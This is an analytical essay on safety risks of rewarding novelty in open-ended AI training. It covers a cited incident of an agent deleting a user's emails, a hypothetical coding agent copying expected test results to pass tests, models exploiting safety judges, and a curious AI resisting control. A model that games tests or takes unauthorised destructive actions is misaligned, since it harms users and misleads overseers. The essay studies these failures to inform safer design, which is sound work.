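Researchers who build open-ended systems raised safety concerns before language models dominated the field. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish between what a designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward measures the goal directly, as accuracy does for a classifier. In open-ended search, the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and study mathematics.

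Ecoffet and colleagues don't treat this gap as wholly bad, since much of what people value in human life has little to do with reproduction. But it gives the designer less control, and comparable attempts have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia for pest control damaged the environment and didn't control the pest.

They also pose a problem they call selective discovery, which is how to find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a simple test, they suggest using novelty search to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever running one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the algorithm normally learns what a behaviour does by running it. They suggest that relationships between kinds of behaviour might help steer the search away from bad ones in advance, but offer few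 firm recommendations.

Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as an ambitious and aggressive form of exploration, and say such systems are unpredictable by design. They think the danger is greater when a system acts on its discoveries immediately. People can examine an unexpected proof or chemical formula before they use it, whereas an unexpected purchase takes effect at once.

Sheth and colleagues turn unpredictability into a formal argument about safety checks. They define the estimated risk of a future output as the harm that an observer expects from it, given what the observer has seen up to time t:

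estimated risk = E[harm of the output | what the observer knows at time t]

An open-ended system can produce one output with an acceptable level of risk and a later one that exceeds it. The system will always go on to produce less predictable outputs, so passing a check today is poor evidence about what it will do next year, which is a good reason to repeat the checks. Later outputs won't necessarily be more harmful, though, because unpredictable outputs can be safe, like the increasingly unusual typefaces from Hughes and colleagues' imaginary lab.

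The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite don't show whether rewarding novelty makes a model unpredictable. In one, an agent running on software called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after the software shortened the agent's working memory and dropped an instruction to ask for confirmation first. Sheth and colleagues present this as an early sign of the unpredictability they fear, but they do not attribute it to a novelty reward.

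### Would a curious AI keep people safe?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could make an AI safer. When he founded the company xAI in 2023, he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use and, he feared, might produce a system with the opposite values.

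Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, replies that being interesting doesn't protect anyone. Scientists find fruit flies interesting, and their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity miserable as a control group, or study simulations of people instead, which would take fewer resources. It might also lose interest, as researchers did when they built colonies of happy rats, learned what they wanted to know, and went back to less pleasant experiments. Fortune (2023) makes a similar point with a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them.

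Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI on purpose. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. If curiosity means seeking complexity, the AI would prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are better satisfied by something boring than by anything people care about. The noisy TV is a small, real example of this.

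His remaining objection is that a maximally curious AI might be less useful and harder to control. If a developer asked it for help with a safety problem, it might prefer to study insects. Developers could tell an obedient AI to try being curious, then to stop if the results were bad, but an AI that was curious above all else would have no reason to stop.

xAI's later emphasis on "truth-seeking" drew similar criticism. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that happy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. It also recalls that xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That episode shows how badly an instruction can misfire, but it involved no reward for novelty.

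These arguments are convincing against making curiosity the highest goal of a powerful AI. Adding a small novelty bonus to a mathematics reward is much more modest. The arguments would apply to it more directly if the bonus gave the model a lasting preference for novelty that carried over to other tasks. Researchers could test for this by giving the trained model dull work and seeing whether it stays on task.

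### Gates, permissions and safe places to explore

A correctness gate, which gives the novelty bonus only to correct answers, removes much of the incentive to refuse or wander. But it still rewards correct answers that a model obtains in a forbidden way. Suppose a coding agent finds the file of expected test results and copies them into its program, and no other rollout does this. The program passes every test, so the agent receives both the full task reward and the largest novelty bonus.

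Preventing this requires a separate check on whether the agent's actions were allowed. A rollout that breaks a rule should earn less than any permitted rollout. If it lost only the novelty bonus, it would still be rewarded for passing the tests. Sheth and colleagues similarly want novelty measures to account for how close an output comes to a safety limit. They suggest formal rules for simple environments and language-model judges for text, though a model can learn to exploit a safety judge just as it can an originality judge.

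They also suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour known to be safe. For text, this requires a good measure of distance. "Delete the duplicate files" and "delete the files" are nearly identical as text, but the second could destroy a year's work. They also propose limiting how much each output may differ from the last, but many small changes can still add up to a large one.

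Restricting novelty rewards to bounded domains avoids some of these difficulties. If a computer checks proofs line by line, a model can't spend money or delete anything by submitting a strange one. Sheth and colleagues accept looser safety guarantees in art and games than in robotics or medicine, and say their concern is unconstrained deployment where failures would be severe or irreversible. If software can reset the environment after every episode, the agent can recover from any mistake, which is the assumption that Cohen and colleagues dropped.

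The protection ends when the agent leaves the training environment and keeps the habits it learned there. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from this transfer. They propose training agents in a crude simulation and testing them in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. A shopping agent could be tested the same way, by training it with a novelty bonus in one simulated shop and then counting its unauthorized purchases in a more realistic one.

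### Sameness carries risks too

Leaving out the novelty reward doesn't remove these risks, and uniform output has costs for safety as well as for creativity. *Rubric Curriculum RL* identifies one of them in systems that learn from their own judgements. If a judge picks the better of two responses, the expected gain in quality over a single response is:

gain = average difference in quality between two responses × the judge's skill above chance

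Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two responses typically differ by 0.2, and a judge picks the better one 80% of the time. Because that is 0.3 above chance, the judge's choice improves quality by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on average over choosing at random. If the model's responses all become equally good or equally bad, the gain is zero however skilled the judge is, and the model has nothing left to learn from. Variety helps here only if the responses differ in quality, and new wording may not make them differ.

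Uniformity also makes testing less reliable. Hong and colleagues found that a tester rewarded only for provoking toxic replies soon began repeating a few prompts that worked. Adding randomness through an entropy bonus or a higher temperature barely widened its coverage, because a few dissimilar prompts can look varied and still miss most weaknesses. A developer who relied on it could fix every failure the tester found and still release a model with many others.
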